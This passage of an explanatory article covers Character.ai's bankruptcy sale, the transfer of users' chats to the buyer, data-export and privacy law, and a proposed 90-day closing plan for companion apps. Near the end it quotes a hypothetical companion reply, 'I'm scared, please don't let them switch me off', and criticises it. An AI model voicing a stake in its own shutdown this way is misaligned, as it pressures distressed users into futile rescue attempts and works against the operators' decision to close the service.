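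A shutdown of Character.ai was a real possibility. The company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and 28 potential buyers had produced only one offer, which was unusable. Its banker blamed the lawsuits and investigations against the company (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that about 12 million people used the platform each month and that company filings put use at about two hours a day, so a shutdown would have left people who used it that much with a large gap in their day.

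The company did well to announce the closure while everything still worked, link to a page of support resources, and tell people how to export their data or delete their accounts. But it gave no closing date and promised no minimum notice, so anyone who waited for a date before saving their chats risked losing them. It kept billing subscribers as usual and said only that it intended to warn them before any change that affected paid features.

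Users then spent seven weeks not knowing whether the service would survive. On December 2 the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the AI models. The firm was less than three weeks old, and Character.AI had tried to keep the firm's backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge accepted the firm's opening bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

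Press reports give several prices because they include different things. Smirks and Pangs opened the bidding at $10 million in cash and won with $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The winning bid also included other kinds of payment worth at least $7 million, which brings it to the "over $32 million" that the company announced. Disney's separate $20 million deal is for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and does not include the app or the chats.

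As of December 5 the court hadn't approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon will hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both sales around December 31. The platform also has a backup bidder, so a shutdown now looks unlikely.

### Who gets the chats

A sale keeps the companions running, but it also gives users' private chats to a company they didn't choose. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms of the opening bid for Character.AI, which stores the chats of over 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them held by minors. Under that bid, the buyer would also get location-related data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

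The opening agreement didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and didn't limit how it could use the data or pass it on. The buyer would not even have had to honour deletion requests, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. In October, a coalition of states had set nine conditions for any buyer. Character.AI then filed a standard contract for bidders that contained none of them, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, though the judge could still add such conditions to the order approving the sale.

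Character.AI replies that it isn't selling to a data buyer, and that the information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says it won't transfer any account belonging to a user under 18, or any data associated with one. This meets much of the states' minimum demand, to leave out children's conversations and other sensitive information. But the states also object to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors. A 19-year-old who confided in a character at 15 now has an adult account, and a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date effectively has one too. The company's announcement doesn't mention either case.

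Continuity is a good reason to move the history of someone who talks to a character every night, but a poor reason to move everyone's. With more than 21 million US accounts and about 12 million monthly users, roughly 9 million or more accounts must have been idle in a given month, unless many people hold several. The holders of those idle accounts may have left years ago and gain nothing from the transfer.

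The company could instead leave each chat history where it is until the user logs in and agrees to move it, then delete any history the user hasn't claimed by a set date. The deal, however, depended on a court order that would move the chats without further consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data behind them. Those are fair questions, especially because a therapist character had told a tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me". But a pause would cost the company millions of dollars a month and might lead to the shutdown that users feared. Asking for consent at login would protect former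 users while letting current users keep their companions.

### What a user can take away

What a user experiences as one companion is several separate things, and different people control them.

| Part | What it contributes | Who usually controls it | Whether the user can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the replies | The developer or its supplier | No, unless the model is openly available |
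| Developer's instructions | Set limits and much of the manner | The company | Rarely |
| Persona description | Gives the name, character and backstory | Whoever wrote it, on the company's servers | Yes, if the user wrote it or can see it |
| Memory | Stores notes about the user and the relationship | The company | Only if the export includes it |
| Logs | Record what both sides wrote | The company | Usually, as a copy |

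On Character.AI, the persona a user talks to may have been written by another user. Before closing, a company should therefore ask the writers whether it may give their descriptions to the people who talk to those characters. In some cases, neither the company nor the writer has the right to share the description. Disney, for example, sent Character.AI a legal demand to stop using Disney characters without permission.

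An export gives the user only text, which isn't enough to recreate the companion. The logs record how the companion behaved, but they don't contain the model that produced the behaviour, and chatting ordinarily leaves that model unchanged. A different model can read the logs and imitate the style, but its own habits of warmth, humour and caution show as soon as the user raises something the logs don't cover.

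Length is another obstacle. Li's 700,000 words would fill about eight novels, and having a model process all of them before every reply would be slow and expensive. Software usually selects relevant passages or uses a summary instead, so the new companion may have access to the date of an anniversary but not to the context that made a joke about dumplings funny.

Some people are still satisfied after moving a companion to another service. One user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Another could only "partially 'reincarnate'" a companion on Google's Gemini. Many users think of the companion as separate from the software that runs it, so moving it makes sense to them. A few think the companion is the model itself, so for them no file can restore it.

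An export should include both sides of the conversation, the saved memories and any persona text the user has. It should come in formats that both people and software can read. The company should say plainly that another AI may sound different, because a user who expects to get the same companion back may spend months adjusting prompts. It should also warn users that uploading the file to another service gives that company everything they confided.

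### What the law requires

Few laws deal directly with how to close a companion service. Under European Union consumer law, a contract term may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds, but the law doesn't define reasonable notice in days. The American companion laws described earlier mostly concern disclosure and safety, so an American user's right to notice depends largely on the company's own terms.

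Users have stronger rights to a copy of their data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to supply it. They can also get the data they provided in a machine-readable form and move it to another service. This right clearly covers a user's own messages but may not cover the companion's replies, which would leave the user with only half of the conversation. California residents can also request a copy from larger businesses, which normally have 45 days to respond.

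China's Personal Information Protection Law also gives people a right to copy their data, but it requires companies to delete personal information once they stop providing the service. A Chinese company therefore has to let users export their data before it closes the service.

In the United States, bankruptcy law also restricts the sale of personal data. If a company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personally identifiable information, the Bankruptcy Code allows a sale that breaks the promise only after the appointment of a privacy ombudsman and a court hearing. The court must also find that no one has shown that the sale would violate other laws. The states' claim that their own laws forbid the sale of these chats bears directly on that finding. The Code sets these limits on paper, but Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, says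 that in practice bankruptcy lets a company "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

### A 90-day closing timetable

No study has established the right length of notice, so ninety days is a judgment. It allows two months of conversation, then a month when the companion is gone but the company's staff are still there. For example, an adult companion app that announces its closure on September 1 could keep the companion running through October and its staff in place through November.

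| Day | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 0 (September 1) | Announces the dates and the reason in the app and by email. Stops sign-ups and renewals. Opens the export tool, the refund page and a support line. |
| 1 to 14 | Has trained staff contact users who have recently talked about suicide. Answers common questions publicly. |
| 30 (October 1) | Reminds everyone who hasn't exported their chats. Lets users choose a day for a last conversation. |
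| 53 (October 24) | Sends a final reminder, outside the companion's voice. |
| 60 (October 31) | Ends conversations. Keeps the old chats readable and the export tool open. |
| 60 to 90 | Keeps the support line running and hands over anyone who needs longer help. |
| 90 (November 30) | Deletes chats, memories and risk scores, and confirms this by email. |

Once the company has announced the dates, it shouldn't change them except to correct a serious problem. If users win an extension by protesting, they learn to hope for another. If a buyer might still appear, the company should say so on the first day and give the earliest date the service could end, which Character.AI didn't do.

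Telling users why a service is closing also matters. Some Chinese users suspect that the government wants women to spend less time with AI boyfriends so that they will have more children. A company can't settle that suspicion, but it can say which rule it is responding to and why it is closing the service instead of changing it.

The last conversation should be optional and happen when the user chooses, because a single closing night would overload the servers and the support line. The companion can look back on things the user actually told it, thank them and say goodbye once. It shouldn't ask for one more message or promise a reunion.

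Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed screens for such endings. In one, the companion describes the connection as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end" and tells the user that they will keep what they practised. Another lists friendships the user has kept up and social risks they have taken. The screens are illustrations, and nobody has shown that they reduce grief. They also suit a user who is ready to move on better than one whose app is closing because the company has run out of money. It would have been insulting, for example, to tell Li that her boyfriend's disappearance was a celebration of her growth.

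A company may already hold risk scores like the ones in Character.AI's files. It can use them to decide whom staff contact first, but many of the scores will be wrong, so the message should suit someone who is fine: "The app is closing on October 31. If you'd like to talk to a person about it, you can call us today or reply to this email." Someone who disclosed a plan for suicide last week should be asked about it directly and given a route to crisis care. The company should also arrange in advance for an outside service to support users after the closure, since its own support line will be gone by December.

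Deletion on day 90 must cover backups and suppliers' copies. If a court requires the company to keep some records for a lawsuit, the company should tell users which ones and who can see them. The risk scores have no use once support ends, and they would be among the most damaging things to sell.

All this costs money, which closing companies tend to lack. At Character.AI's rate of loss, 90 days would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about the cash in the winning bid. A real wind-down would cost less, because the company would stop advertising and taking on new users, but it would still need to plan before the money ran out. It could set aside a closing reserve while it is financially healthy. If it can afford only two weeks of conversation, it should still keep the export and the support line open for the remaining 76 days, since storing text costs far less than running a model.

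### "Are you going to die?"

Users will ask the companion about the closure as soon as they see the announcement, so the company has to put the facts in the model's instructions before announcing it, as it does with an update.

If the user is sincere, the companion could say: "The app closes on October 31, and you won't be able to talk to me after that. It isn't like a person dying. I'm an AI, and most researchers think systems like me don't feel anything. You didn't cause this, and you don't have to save me. You can keep a copy of our chats. How are you feeling about it?"

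This reply answers the practical question first, because the user mainly wants to know whether they are about to lose the companion. "I'm a language model, so I can't die" doesn't answer that question, and "I'll always be with you" is false. The worst answer is "I'm scared, please don't let them switch me off", because it encourages the user to attempt a rescue that can't succeed.

While a company is still looking for a buyer, the honest answer is less comforting: "I don't know. The company will close the app if it can't find a buyer, but it hasn't set a date. It's worth saving our chats tonight."

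Knox and colleagues suggest that a positive story about what happens to the companion could reduce distress. This seems harmless in a fantasy that an adult has chosen, where a companion playing a ship's captain could sail for home in the last scene. But if the user sincerely asks what will happen to the companion, the same story would be untrue, and it might lead the user to look for the captain in other apps.

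If the user answers "then I'm coming with you", the companion should drop any story and ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" It should then help them reach a person immediately, regardless of that evening's timetable.

A companion that imitates a dead relative, as ABC News reports some in China do, needs a different answer. A son who asks his recreated mother whether she is going to die has already lost her once. The AI should stop speaking as her and reply as itself: "I'm the AI that has been writing as your mum. This service closes on October 31. The messages and recordings you gave us are still yours, and you can download them today. Would you like to talk about her?"
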